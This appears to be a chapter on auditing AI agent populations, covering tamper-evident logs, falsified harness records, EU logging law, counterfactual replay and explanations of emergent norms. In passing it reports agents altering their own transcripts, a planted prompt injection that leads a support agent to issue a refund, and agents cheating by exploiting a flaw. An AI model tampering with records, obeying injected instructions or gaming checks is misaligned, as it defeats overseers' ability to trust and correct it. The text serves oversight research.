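Even with a good hash function, a log reveals tampering only if someone outside the forger's control holds a copy of a digest. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, warns that someone with enough access could rewrite the system's whole chain, and that only an outside copy would reveal the change.

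### Proving that one entry belongs to a large log

To check an entry in a chain, a verifier must work through every entry between it and a trusted digest. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining digests in pairs. Each pair of entries gets a joint digest, each pair of those digests gets another, and so on up to a single digest, the root.

In a log of eight entries, for example, proving that entry 3 belongs takes three other digests: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8. The person checking combines entry 3's digest with each in turn and compares the result with the trusted root. Doubling the log adds one digest to the proof, so a proof for a million entries needs about 20.

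Crosby and Wallach tested a version of this on a log of 80 million events. Their proofs took about 3 kilobytes each, whereas a hash chain would have needed an average of 40 million digests. Their tree can also prove that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. *Right to History* (2026) cites Certificate Transparency as a working precedent. It is a system of public logs that covers billions of the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

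Bindschaedler and colleagues tested what each layer of protection adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone exposed edits at nine of ten positions but missed the edit to the last event, which had no later entry to check it against. Adding a Merkle tree for every 100 events exposed all ten edits. Neither layer could detect a fork, in which the keeper writes two histories from a common beginning and shows them to different people. Each history is consistent on its own, so detecting the fork requires a root that everyone can see.

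The recorder therefore publishes its roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. The projected cost for 100,000 events was $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. At one event per second, an intruder could still rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of events, because the recorder would not yet have published a root covering them.

Crosby and Wallach also stress that someone has to check the log. If a log's keeper knows that nobody will ever check a particular root, the keeper can alter the entries beneath it without being caught.

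### Unaltered, in order, complete and true

An investigator wants a log's entries to be unaltered, in order, complete and true. Once the recorder has committed the entries to a hash chain or tree and someone else holds the root, cryptography can reveal later changes to their content or order. It cannot show that the recorder logged every event or that the entries were accurate when written.

Even a secure order of entries can be misread, because when two agents act at the same time, the recorder must still write one entry before the other. If a-31 and a-32 both wrote "#4" in the same second, a-31's entry might come first even though a-32 never saw a-31's edit. Agent Flight Recorder marks simultaneous events for this reason. The items-in-view field would also show that neither agent had seen the other's edit.

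*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that signatures and hash chains cannot make up for missing entries. Suppose an agent's log shows two emails, each with the required approval. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases and its digests are correct, so nobody can tell from the log alone which happened.

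Comparing an agent's log with an independent record can reveal actions missing from the log. In an illustration by Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail server's own log shows four from the same account. This mismatch does not establish that the agent sent the fourth email, because a person could have used the account.

Zhao and colleagues also note an asymmetry between refuting a claim and supporting it, which applies to the search for a norm's origin. One authentic earlier use is enough to refute the claim that agent C was the first to write "dov", but supporting the claim requires evidence that no earlier use is missing from the record. The claim that nobody proposed a norm is just as hard to support, because a single unrecorded message could refute it. The German wiki's record covers edits to four sites, so neither claim can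 extend beyond those sites.

Records of real agents have gaps. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the records written by an agent's harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its actions. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one action at a time. When a model requested several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Model requests were missing from its records of 19 of 28 runs, although each record looked complete.

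Dai and colleagues also made another harness falsify its record as it ran. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The harness's own hash chain passed every check in all 28 runs because the record was false from the start. A separate program kept a second record of the traffic between the harness and the model, which exposed the falsification in all 28 runs.

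The second record worked nearly as well on cases the researchers had not prepared for. With the comparison rules fixed in advance, it detected 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. Careful reading was much less reliable. In a related test, human readers identified 37% of altered records by majority vote. One AI model identified 85%, but it also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered ones. None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

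A second record can also contain a falsehood. In a further experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the record of the traffic between them also contained the false result. The second writer had separately logged how the test program ended, and that log exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

Agents themselves may interfere with records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evaluator METR found that agents in a July 2026 incident had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined.

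A true entry can still contain a false statement. The sample entry is true if a-31 wrote "#4: 7.2%" at the recorded time and place, even if the correct figure was 6.8%.

### Exposure without proof of influence

Even if the log is unaltered, in order, complete and true, it does not show why a-31 wrote "#4". The agent had two uses of "#3" in view and a note in memory that recommended "#". It might have copied the page, followed the note or responded to both. Its training might also have led it to write "#4" even if it had seen neither.

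Wang and colleagues distinguish between "use" and "depend on." A step uses an item when the item goes into it, and software can record this as it happens. To say that the step depends on the item means that it would have gone differently without it. A log can't show this because it concerns something that did not happen, so an investigator has to infer it, for example by running the step again without the item.

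PROV's "used" link has the same limit. The writing step "used" all 20 recent edits because they were in the model's input, even if none of them affected the output.

An agent can match the wiki page without having been influenced by it. In the worked example with "confirmed", about one in six of the agents that matched the page would have written the word whatever they saw. Their log entries would look exactly like the copies.

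A text search can also miss influence. An agent might read three pages that use "#", store a note that says "keep labels short", and later invent a different short label. A search for "#" would not connect that label to the pages. Wang and colleagues note that influence becomes difficult to track once agents summarise or paraphrase what they have read.

The log can prove that an agent gave a reason, but not that the reason was the real one. Wang and colleagues treat an agent's stated reasons as the weakest kind of link, because the passage an agent cites may have played no part in its decision, while its explanation may leave out a stored note that did.

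Removing one item at a time can also give the wrong answer. If the page and the note were each enough to make a-31 write "#4", removing only one would not change what it wrote. An investigator who tested them separately would conclude that neither mattered, although removing both might have led the agent to write "R4".

A record of exposure is more useful for ruling sources out. If "#" appeared nowhere in an agent's prompt, page, feed or memories, the agent cannot have copied it from another agent during the run. With a complete record, an investigator could count how many agents wrote "R4" without having seen it, which would show whether the label had one inventor or several. The wiki's edit history cannot show this because it does not record what each agent had seen.

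### Volume and privacy

Recording everything an agent has in view can take a lot of space. If an agent takes 1,000 steps with 100,000 characters in view at each, copying all of that text into the log entries would take about 100 megabytes. Most of the text stays the same from one step to the next, so the log can store each item once and refer to it by its digest. With 50 items in view at each step and 32 bytes per digest, the references take 1.6 megabytes.

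The protection itself adds little storage or delay. Entries in Agent Flight Recorder took 512 bytes each, compared with 272 for a plain log, and the typical delay was about 48 microseconds. The second record in Dai and colleagues' study was 2.78 times the size of the records it was used to check, mainly because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept every version.

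Reading the log is harder than storing it. METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Separating the log into clear fields makes it easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain log for a particular safety check, only one of the 79 matches was correct. Searching the corresponding field in their structured log returned only the correct match.

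A log of everything the agents saw also copies any private information in it. Agent Flight Recorder therefore encrypts the full text and stores it separately from the digests. Each event has its own key, so an operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the others.

The system in *aiAuthZ* erases old text but keeps the digests, so the chain still passes every check. The log then proves that an agent did something at a certain time, but nobody can search the erased text for the first use of a word. A digest may fail to hide very short texts. If an agent's choice was either M or Q, anyone could calculate both digests and see which one matched, unless the system had mixed random data into the text before computing the digest.

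Crosby and Wallach offer a more selective method, in which the log's keeper deletes ordinary events and proves that every event marked "important" is still there. This suits bank transfers better than norms, because the first "#4" on a page would have looked trivial when an agent wrote it, so nobody would have marked it.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help monitor it in use. Logs for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data must also include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

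These duties do not apply yet. They begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the first of these dates from 2 August 2026.

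Article 12 does not require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection. Zhao and colleagues add that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them. Technical standards may supply some of this detail, but in September 2026 the international standard on AI logging was still a final draft and its European counterpart was awaiting approval.

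Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to keep the logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, BAUER GROUP's compliance notes. A norm could easily last longer than the record of how it began.

Many agent populations may fall outside these rules, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to. Article 12 also does not address linking one system's log to another's. If a label passed between two companies' agents, both companies could meet the logging requirement without either having a record of where the label crossed over.

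## Replaying a logged run to test whether the norm was inevitable

Even a complete and accurate log records only one run, so researchers have to run the population again to find out whether a different norm could have emerged. The best-known experiment of this kind used people rather than AI agents.

### One music market in eight worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the Music Lab, an experiment in which 14,341 people could use a website to listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

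The researchers randomly assigned each person in this second group to one of eight "worlds", where they saw only the downloads from their own world. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, and drew visitors from the same source. They differed only in who arrived, in what order, and what those people chose.

Downloads in the group that saw no download counts measured each song's own appeal. In the eight worlds, the most appealing songs seldom flopped and the least appealing seldom became hits, but the rest could finish at almost any rank. A song's share of downloads varied more between two worlds than between two random halves of the group without counts. The variation between worlds was even greater in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity.

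An investigator with a full log of one world could have traced its biggest hit to the early visitors who downloaded it. Salganik and colleagues point out that hits look predictable afterwards because people who can see one another's choices appear to agree about what is good. The investigator would need to compare the other worlds to see that the hits were not predictable.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with language-model agents. Each of 13 models supplied the agents for one world without counts and sixteen with them. The agents chose four of 48 newly written songs by title, read the lyrics and recommended any they liked.

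The worlds diverged for every model with counts, although two halves of the same population recommended almost the same songs without them. When the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted the next 690 agents' choices better than the songs' own appeal did, also for every model. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, later downloads matched the songs' appeal more closely than earlier ones did. The agents' worlds showed no consistent correction of this kind. The comparison with people is loose, because the agents read lyrics instead of listening to music and there was no matching experiment with people.

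Parallel worlds show how likely an outcome was at the start. They don't show when it became likely, or which events made it so.

### How a replay works

A counterfactual replay starts from the middle of a logged run, at a moment called the branch point. It has four steps:

1. Restore the saved state of the population at the branch point.
2. Change one thing, or leave everything as it was.
3. Run the population forward many times.
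4. Compare how often each norm emerges with the change and without it.

The saved state has to include everything that could affect what happens next, such as the agents' memories, any shared pages and whose turn it is. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a simulator that stores such a state after every round, including each agent's past prompts and its record of what it has been exposed to. A user can start a new run from any saved round, and the new run shares the original's history up to that round.

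### Causal Agent Replay

The most detailed methods come from research on why single agents fail at tasks. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and refund an order in full. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The damage happens when the agent issues the refund, but the mistake was its decision one step earlier.

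Shah treats the run as a structural causal model, in which each event results from earlier events and chance. At step k the agent sees a state s<sub>k</sub>, which contains its instructions and everything that has happened so far. It draws an action a<sub>k</sub> from the probabilities the language model assigns in that state. Its tools return a result o<sub>k</sub>, which becomes part of the next state. At the end, a scoring rule rates the run from 0 to 1.

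A researcher can then change one part of the run and let it continue from there. Shah's program can redraw an action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or use a different model from that step on. Redrawing an action changes only the random draw, so it shows how much the outcome depended on what the agent happened to do at that step.

Redrawing an early step also redraws every step after it. If the researcher redraws the harmless order lookup, some replays will end without a refund, because the agent also remakes the decision that follows. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which redrawing still measurably changes the outcome, and calls that step the point of commitment.

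This rule cannot divide responsibility between steps that cause a failure only in combination. Shah handles these cases with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit. Suppose a run fails only if steps 1 and 2 both go wrong. Both went wrong in the recorded run, but each goes wrong only 30% of the time when redrawn.

| Steps kept as recorded | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9% |
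| Step 1 only | 30% |
| Step 2 only | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

Keeping step 1 raises the chance of failure by 21 points if step 2 is redrawn and by 70 points if step 2 is also kept. The Shapley value of step 1 is the average of these, 45.5 points, and step 2 has the same value. Together they add up to 91 points, the difference between keeping both steps and keeping neither. Redrawing one step at a time would give 91 points to step 1 and 70 to step 2, for a total of 161 points, far more than that difference.

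Shah built an artificial system with this structure and added a third step that had no influence. The program estimated the three shares at 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. In another artificial system, it correctly identified which of three steps was decisive. These tests show the method works when the causes are few and simple, but real agent runs are much messier.

### Turn Surgery and the case for running the counterfactual

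In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) selected 237 ordinary conversations in which a model had done worse when given a task piece by piece than when given it all at once. Their method, Turn Surgery, replaces one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", replays the user's recorded messages and has the model generate its later replies again.

In 151 of the 237 conversations, at least one such replacement improved the final answer. In 100 of those, several different replacements each improved it, so even a conversation with one model often has no single reply that determined the outcome.

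Some of this improvement could come from giving the model a second try, so Li and colleagues compared edited replays with replays that kept the original reply, using 40 conversations with one model. The edits still raised the score by an average of 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 219 edits, 57 helped, 35 hurt and 127 made no difference.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, want this kind of evidence to become standard. They argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on its history should restore the agent's state, change only the history it sees and run it again. They accept an estimate that takes less work if its maker has checked it against such runs. Many studies of agent failures instead have a person or a language model read the transcript and name the cause. According to Shah, language models identify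 the right step only about 14% of the time on one widely used test.

They also want researchers to report how closely a restored but unedited run matches the original. They found no reported measurement of this for any of the methods they examined, including Causal Agent Replay.

In their own test, the researchers saved 24 states of a software environment whose tools failed at random, restored each state five times and continued every copy with the same fixed program instead of a language model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the random-number generator's position. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched. The final score was the same in every case, so anyone checking only the score would have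 missed the problem.

### When the outcome is a norm

These methods were designed for failures, which a rule can usually score from a single agent's run. A norm is a pattern across a population, so researchers first have to decide when a population has one. For a naming game, they could use Ashery and colleagues' threshold, which required 95% of recent encounters to be matches. They also have to include "no agreement yet" as a possible outcome, because some replays will end before the agents agree. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment, only a minority of populations had a single name after about 200 rounds.

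Coined names are a further problem because a replay may never produce the same one. Researchers replaying the run in which agents coined "cold hands" for independent reviewers could count how often that expression reappeared or how often any expression for such reviewers caught on, and the two counts could be very different.

Shapley values also become harder to interpret. In the four-agent naming game, A said "dov" in game 5 after hearing it from C in game 3. Calculating the value of game 5 would require replays that keep A's "dov" but redraw game 3, and in some of those A would have to say a word it had never heard.

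One of the edits that Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend is particularly well suited to studying norms. It keeps the wording of a message but changes its apparent source. Researchers could show an agent the label "#3" once as another agent's edit and once as its own earlier note. If the agent copied the label much more often in the first case, that would be evidence that it was following the others, as the definition of a convention requires.

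No study seems to have saved a population partway through forming a norm and replayed it from there. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) used a similar method. It ran thirty social-deduction games, in which agents discuss and vote over several simulated days, and saved the state at the start of each day. It then replayed each day with one player's speeches reworded, alongside unedited replays for comparison. However, it measured the agents' decisions rather than the emergence of a norm.

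In *ODD+LLM*, the closest study in subject, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt the naming game with 24 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents and the letters Q and M. They ran each of eight versions 20 times from the start. The original instructions asked the model to predict Player 1's choice as an outside observer, and M won 7 of the 20 runs. When the instructions addressed the model as a player instead, M won all 20, and the agents agreed about three times faster.

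Whether M was bound to win therefore depended on a detail of the instructions that someone rebuilding the experiment could easily overlook. A replay uses the original instructions, so it can show that a norm was inevitable under them but not that it would still emerge if the wording changed. The other six versions varied details such as the layout of the agent's memory, and M won between 6 and 11 of 20 runs in each.

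Downes and colleagues treat all seven observer versions as compatible with a fair coin, which is true of each version separately. Across all seven, however, M won 56 of 140 runs, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. The agents may therefore have favoured Q, even though 68% of them chose M when their memories were empty.

### Keeping chance fixed or redrawing it

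A replay can test whether a norm was inevitable only if researchers redraw the chance events. If they restart the four-agent naming game after game 2 with the same pairings and random word choices, "dov" wins every time, but if they redraw both, it wins half the time.

Replaying the run with chance held fixed instead shows what an event did in the history that actually happened. Suppose that game 3, in which C said "dov" to A, had not happened, but games 4 and 5 still paired the same agents. In game 4, D says "dov" to B as before. In game 5, A knows only "kip", so it says "kip" to B and they succeed. The population ends up evenly split, so game 3 was necessary for the agreement originally reached in game 5. With chance redrawn, removing game 3 lowers the probability that "dov" wins from 69% to 50%.

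The example also shows a limit of holding chance fixed. The log covers only five games, so it doesn't include the chance events that would settle the new tie. In game 5, A originally chose at random between two words, but in the replay A has only one, so the recorded choice no longer applies.

Replays are harder to compare when the agents are language models, even if they reuse the same random numbers. A model picks each word by comparing a random number with its probabilities. If a small edit lowers an agent's chance of playing M from 60% to 50%, the same random number can give M in one replay and Q in the other. The agent's partner then remembers a different move in each replay, and soon the recorded random numbers are applied to entirely different conversations. Shah wanted to reuse the random numbers to isolate a step's direct effect, but left this for later work because it was difficult.

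The two kinds of replay also need different checks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp require a replay that reuses the original random draws to match the original run exactly. If the draws are new, the restored runs only have to behave like the original on average, which researchers can establish by comparing many restored runs with many original ones.

### How many replays are enough

Suppose that every replay ends in the same norm. Another norm might still be possible but too rare to have appeared. If it has probability p, the chance that n independent replays all miss it is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the largest value of p that the replays leave open at the usual 95% level of confidence:

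p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

| Replays, all with the same norm | Chance of another norm could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Even if twenty runs all end on the same norm, a different norm could still emerge in about one run in seven. All 40 Llama 3 runs ended on M, which leaves a chance of up to 7% that another run would end differently. Most multi-agent experiments have far fewer runs. *Emergence World*, for example, had one run per model, according to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which repeated part of it with three or five runs for each condition.

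These figures apply only to the branch point. If 90% of the agents already use M when the replays begin, 59 wins for M are very weak evidence that M was bound to win from the start.

Measuring the effect of a single event usually takes many more replays than this. In a population of 24 agents that only copy one another, one event changes a name's chance of winning by at most about four percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference, researchers would need roughly 2,300 replays with the event and 2,300 without it.

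### Plotting the norm's probability

Researchers can replay the run from several branch points and plot how likely the eventual norm was at each one. Physicists call this probability the committor. Researchers first used it in statistical mechanics to study rare events such as protein folding. *Statistical Analysis of Tipping Pathways in Agent-Based Models* (Helfmann, Heitzig and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the chance that a system in a given state will reach one set of end states before another. The paper applies the committor to simulated populations and defines tipping points as the states where it is close to one half.

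In a naming game, let q(x) be the chance that M wins from state x. It is 1 if all the agents have settled on M and 0 if they have settled on Q. For every state in between,

q(x) = Σ P(x, y) × q(y)

where P(x, y) is the chance that the next event moves the population from x to y, and the sum covers every possible y. The chance of winning now is thus the average of the chances after the next event. An event can raise or lower it, but nobody can predict which, because any predictable rise would already be part of q(x).

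Under pure copying, no replays are needed, since each name's chance of winning equals its current share. The table below shows this chance for "dap" over the five-agent log of fifteen copying events, leaving out the three events that did not change it.

| Event | Speaker to listener | Chance that "dap" wins afterwards | On a line of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 20% | – |
| 2 | D to C | 40% | yes |
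| 3 | B to D | 20% | no |
| 6 | C to A | 40% | yes |
| 7 | A to E | 60% | yes |
| 8 | B to A | 40% | no |
| 9 | E to D | 60% | yes |
| 10 | D to B | 80% | no |
| 11 | A to C | 60% | no |
| 12 | E to A | 80% | yes |
| 13 | C to B | 60% | no |
| 14 | D to C | 80% | yes |
| 15 | A to B | 100% | yes |

The curve shows that event 10 raised the chance of "dap" as much as any other event did. Tracing backwards made the event look irrelevant because B lost "dap" again at event 13. The agents' final names did not descend from event 10, but it still made the outcome more likely when it happened.

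Each message changes one agent's name, so under pure copying no event can move the curve by more than 1/N, where N is the number of agents. That is 20 percentage points for five agents and 4.2 for 24. A name that begins with one agent out of 24 needs at least 23 rises to win. Researchers can therefore test the idea that a norm arose from many innocuous interactions by comparing the largest single change in the curve with the total rise.

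A sudden jump in the curve indicates a pivotal event. If someone planted a minority committed to M, well above the critical mass, in a population that had agreed on Q, the chance of M would rise from almost zero to nearly 100%. In the DeepMind case, the cheating recurred in independent runs, so prover-theta's discovery of the flaw may have raised the curve only a little.

The shape of the curve also affects how useful Shah's point of commitment is. Redrawing a step means restarting from the state just before it, so the rule picks the last moment when the curve is measurably below 100%. In the five-agent log, that is just before event 15, when A passed "dap" to B. But four of the five agents already agreed by then, and event 15 only completed the agreement. The rule works well when one decision settles the outcome, but for a norm that builds up gradually, it picks the end of the process. With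 more replays, the chosen step could move even later, because smaller gaps below 100% would become measurable.

For language-model agents, researchers have to estimate the curve. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) does something similar for a single text, estimating the distribution of outcomes at successive points and using a statistical test to find abrupt changes. For a population, researchers could start with ten evenly spaced branch points and add more wherever the curve changes most. With 100 replays at each, an estimate near 50% is accurate to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to detect a jump from 10% to 90% but not a four-point step. They could also miss a rise and a fall that cancelled out between two branch points.

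### What gets in the way

A commercial model can answer the same request differently even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because its servers process many users' requests together and small differences in rounding can change the answer. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model, with randomness on but the same seed, none of four repeated answers matched. A model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34. Li and colleagues turned randomness off and ran 60 of their most influential edits three times each, but only 43 had the same kind of effect every time. Researchers therefore can't hold chance fixed when they replay a run on most commercial models. They can still replay it with new random draws, as long as they compare edited replays with unedited ones instead of with the original run.

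Companies withdraw old models, so a replay may have to use a newer one, which tests a different response rule. *Guardrails Between Agents* had to use a later version of Grok because the version in *Emergence World* was no longer available. Outside investigators may never have had access to the original model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to run every model involved in a serious incident, with complete transcripts or environments.

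A faithful replay of the German wiki episode would need the public statistics sites as they were in June 2026. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) notes that text logs cannot restore hidden states, undo irreversible actions or return an external service to its earlier state. Researchers can replace a website with its recorded responses, but a replayed agent may request a page that no agent opened in the original run. Researchers must also prevent replayed agents from sending real emails or editing real sites.

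A naming game with 24 agents that lasts 360 encounters takes 720 calls to a language model. Replaying it 59 times from the start would take about 42,000 calls, and 59 replays from each of ten evenly spaced branch points would take about 234,000. Testing every encounter separately would take more than seven million. Agents that read long pages and use tools need many more calls, and each call takes far more compute. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* avoided some calls by reusing the model's answers up to the first reworded speech.

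Turn Surgery repeats the user's recorded messages after changing one of the model's replies. The user might have responded differently to the new reply, so Li and colleagues limit their conclusions to the messages the user actually sent.

Rerunning one agent while keeping the other agents' messages fixed can hide the effect of an early change on a norm. Suppose researchers change the first label on a wiki page from "#1" to "R1" and rerun only the second agent. It may well write "R2". If the replay then inserts the other agents' recorded edits, the page will fill up with "#3", "#4" and "#5", and the first label will seem to have had little influence. In a full replay, the third agent would have seen "R1" and "R2" and probably continued the pattern. The partial replay measures the direct effect on one agent, so measuring the effect on the norm requires rerunning every agent that the change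 could have influenced.

### Analysis without replay

Methods that need less computation can sometimes answer the same questions. For the two-word naming game, a computer can use the response probabilities that Flint and colleagues stored to simulate thousands of replays from any state without calling the model again. This works only when an agent's choice depends on which of a few possible situations it is in, which was not true of the agents on the wiki.

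A log may also contain many instances of the same choice. The wiki's agents chose between "R4" and "#4" on many separate pages. If the same label became dominant on almost every page, regardless of which came first, its dominance was probably close to inevitable. If the dominant label was usually the one used first on that page, each page's history mattered. Comparing pages requires no access to the model, but the pages were not completely separate worlds like those in the Music Lab, because all the agents could see the same feed of recent edits.

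Where replay is necessary, a program can help choose the branch points. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, trained one to predict which events in a log would have a large effect if removed. It uses 13 features of each event, such as its position in the network of messages and whether its content stayed in an agent's memory. The program picks five events per log. On kinds of logs not seen in training, its picks included 93% of the events that replays had ranked highest. Random picks included 45%, so the logs were short enough for random selection to do fairly well.

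Because the program learned from replays that removed one event at a time, it would tend to miss events when another event could have had the same effect. It would also be of little use for a norm that spread by pure copying, where every event has a small effect. It is better suited to finding the few moments in a long log where a jump is plausible, so that researchers can focus their replays there.

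## What explains the norm, and who answers for it

When a team of AI agents fails, researchers usually look for the agent responsible and the decisive step. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026) surveys the growing range of methods for finding them. A norm that built up through many small influences may have no single responsible agent or decisive step. Investigators need another kind of explanation for such a norm, and anyone seeking redress needs another way to decide who should answer for it.

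### When nearly any history would do

In *Equilibrium explanation*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (1983) argued that a good explanation of an event can leave out what actually caused it. One of his examples was R. A. Fisher's account of why so many species have about as many males as females. Rice (2013) sets out this account in detail in *Moving Beyond Causes*.

Suppose a generation of 100 males and 200 females produces 600 young. Each has one father and one mother, so the average male has six offspring and the average female has three. Parents that produced mostly sons therefore end up with more grandchildren. If offspring inherit the tendency to have sons, males become more common until the numbers are equal and the advantage disappears. A shortage of females would correct itself in the same way.

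A biologist who understands this does not need to know the sex ratio a thousand generations ago, because the result would have been the same, as Sober puts it, "regardless of which of a variety of causal scenarios actually transpired". The result does depend on the resources parents need to raise each offspring. The share of sons at equilibrium is C<sub>2</sub>/(C<sub>1</sub> + C<sub>2</sub>), where C<sub>1</sub> is the amount needed to raise a son and C<sub>2</sub> the amount needed to raise a daughter. If sons need twice as much, they make up a third of births.

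An explanation of this kind may cover only part of a norm. In the four-agent naming game, every history ends in agreement, so the log is needed only to explain why the agents agreed on "dov" rather than "kip", which was equally likely to win after game 2. For Llama 3 agents choosing between Q and M, the response rule explains both why they agree and which letter they choose.

Sober also distinguished between global and local equilibria, as Pendergraft describes in *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation*. A system reaches a global equilibrium from almost any starting point but a local one only from some, so explaining a local equilibrium requires more information about where the system began. Llama populations switched to "Mexican" even after agreeing on "American", so their response rule is nearly enough to explain why they settled on "Mexican". GPT-4o populations could sustain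 either word in every pair tested, so an explanation of which word won must also include the fact that all the agents started with empty memories.

Rice points out that biologists usually assume an infinite population in such models, which removes neutral drift. Flint and colleagues made the same assumption when they calculated which words were bound to win. The assumption can mislead in practice, because chance could still decide between "Black" and "White" in QwQ-32B populations of several thousand agents. Explaining the winner by equilibrium would therefore be wrong for most populations that anyone is likely to run.

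### Patterns that nobody aimed at

An equilibrium explanation does not show how a population got to its end state. Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Invisible-hand explanations* (1978) is about accounts that do, for social patterns that look designed but arise from people going about their own business. According to Curren (1987), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*, she sets three conditions:

- The people involved neither foresee the pattern nor intend it.
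- The explanation identifies a mechanism that combines their separate actions into the pattern.
- The story of how this happens, told stage by stage, sounds like the ordinary course of events.

Her most detailed example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Thirty-five white and 35 black residents live in random order along a row of 70 houses. Each wants to avoid being in the minority among their own house and the four on either side. Dissatisfied residents move to the nearest spot that suits them. After two rounds of moves everyone is satisfied, and the row has split into six segregated clusters that nobody set out to create.

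Curren considers the first condition too strict. A trader may foresee the price of beets and even try to influence it, but that doesn't matter if the trader has no power over it. He would require only that nobody combines foresight, effort and power. His version suits language models better. Many of the models that Barrie and Törnberg questioned predicted that a naming game would end in agreement, but no ordinary agent could make a whole population choose M. Experimenters who plant a large enough committed minority have all three, so the resulting norm has no invisible-hand explanation.

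Curren also objects that a list of stages is not a mechanism, because an explanation must include the principles that lead from one stage to the next. For people, these are mostly principles of rational choice. A provenance log lists the stages but omits the agents' response rule, which is the principle that connects them.

The third condition is the hardest to apply to AI agents. After failing twice, Llama 3.1 agents switched letters much more often when it meant playing M than when it meant playing Q. Readers would not guess this difference from their sense of what is normal, even though switching after two failures may seem ordinary, so measured response probabilities have to replace that intuition.

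### When the actual history explains more

David Lewis held that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". Wesley Salmon thought an explanation should identify some of the actual processes that produced the event. If more causal information always made an explanation better, a full log would always be a better explanation than an argument like Fisher's.

Pendergraft rejects that conclusion while defending the view that every explanation needs some causal information. Potochnik's *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* illustrates how more detail can make an explanation worse. A cup of coffee is at 70 degrees Fahrenheit because the office is at 70 degrees and the cup has been there for hours. An account of how the heat escaped would be more detailed, but it might not show that any other drink left there would have reached the same temperature.

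Some philosophers count the simple explanation as causal too, because warming the office would warm the coffee. By that standard, the response rule and the network are causes of a norm, although neither is an event in the log. Much of the dispute is therefore about what "cause" means, and an investigator can use both kinds of explanation without taking a side.

Whether to explain a norm by its history depends on the question. Potochnik notes that when a slight change in any of many factors would have altered the result, tracing the actual process may be the only available explanation. That is true of "dap" in the log of fifteen copying events, and probably of "#4" on a particular wiki page. When replays nearly always end in the same norm, its history is a poor guide to preventing it, because removing the first user would change little.

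Even then, the history explains things that an equilibrium cannot. Prover-theta's discovery explains why the cheating in the DeepMind run began when it did. Only the record can show whether somebody tried to plant a norm that would have become established anyway, or who was harmed before anyone noticed it.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to measure how much one of many causes contributed to an outcome. Let k be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. Its degree of responsibility is

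1 / (k + 1)

Anything that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

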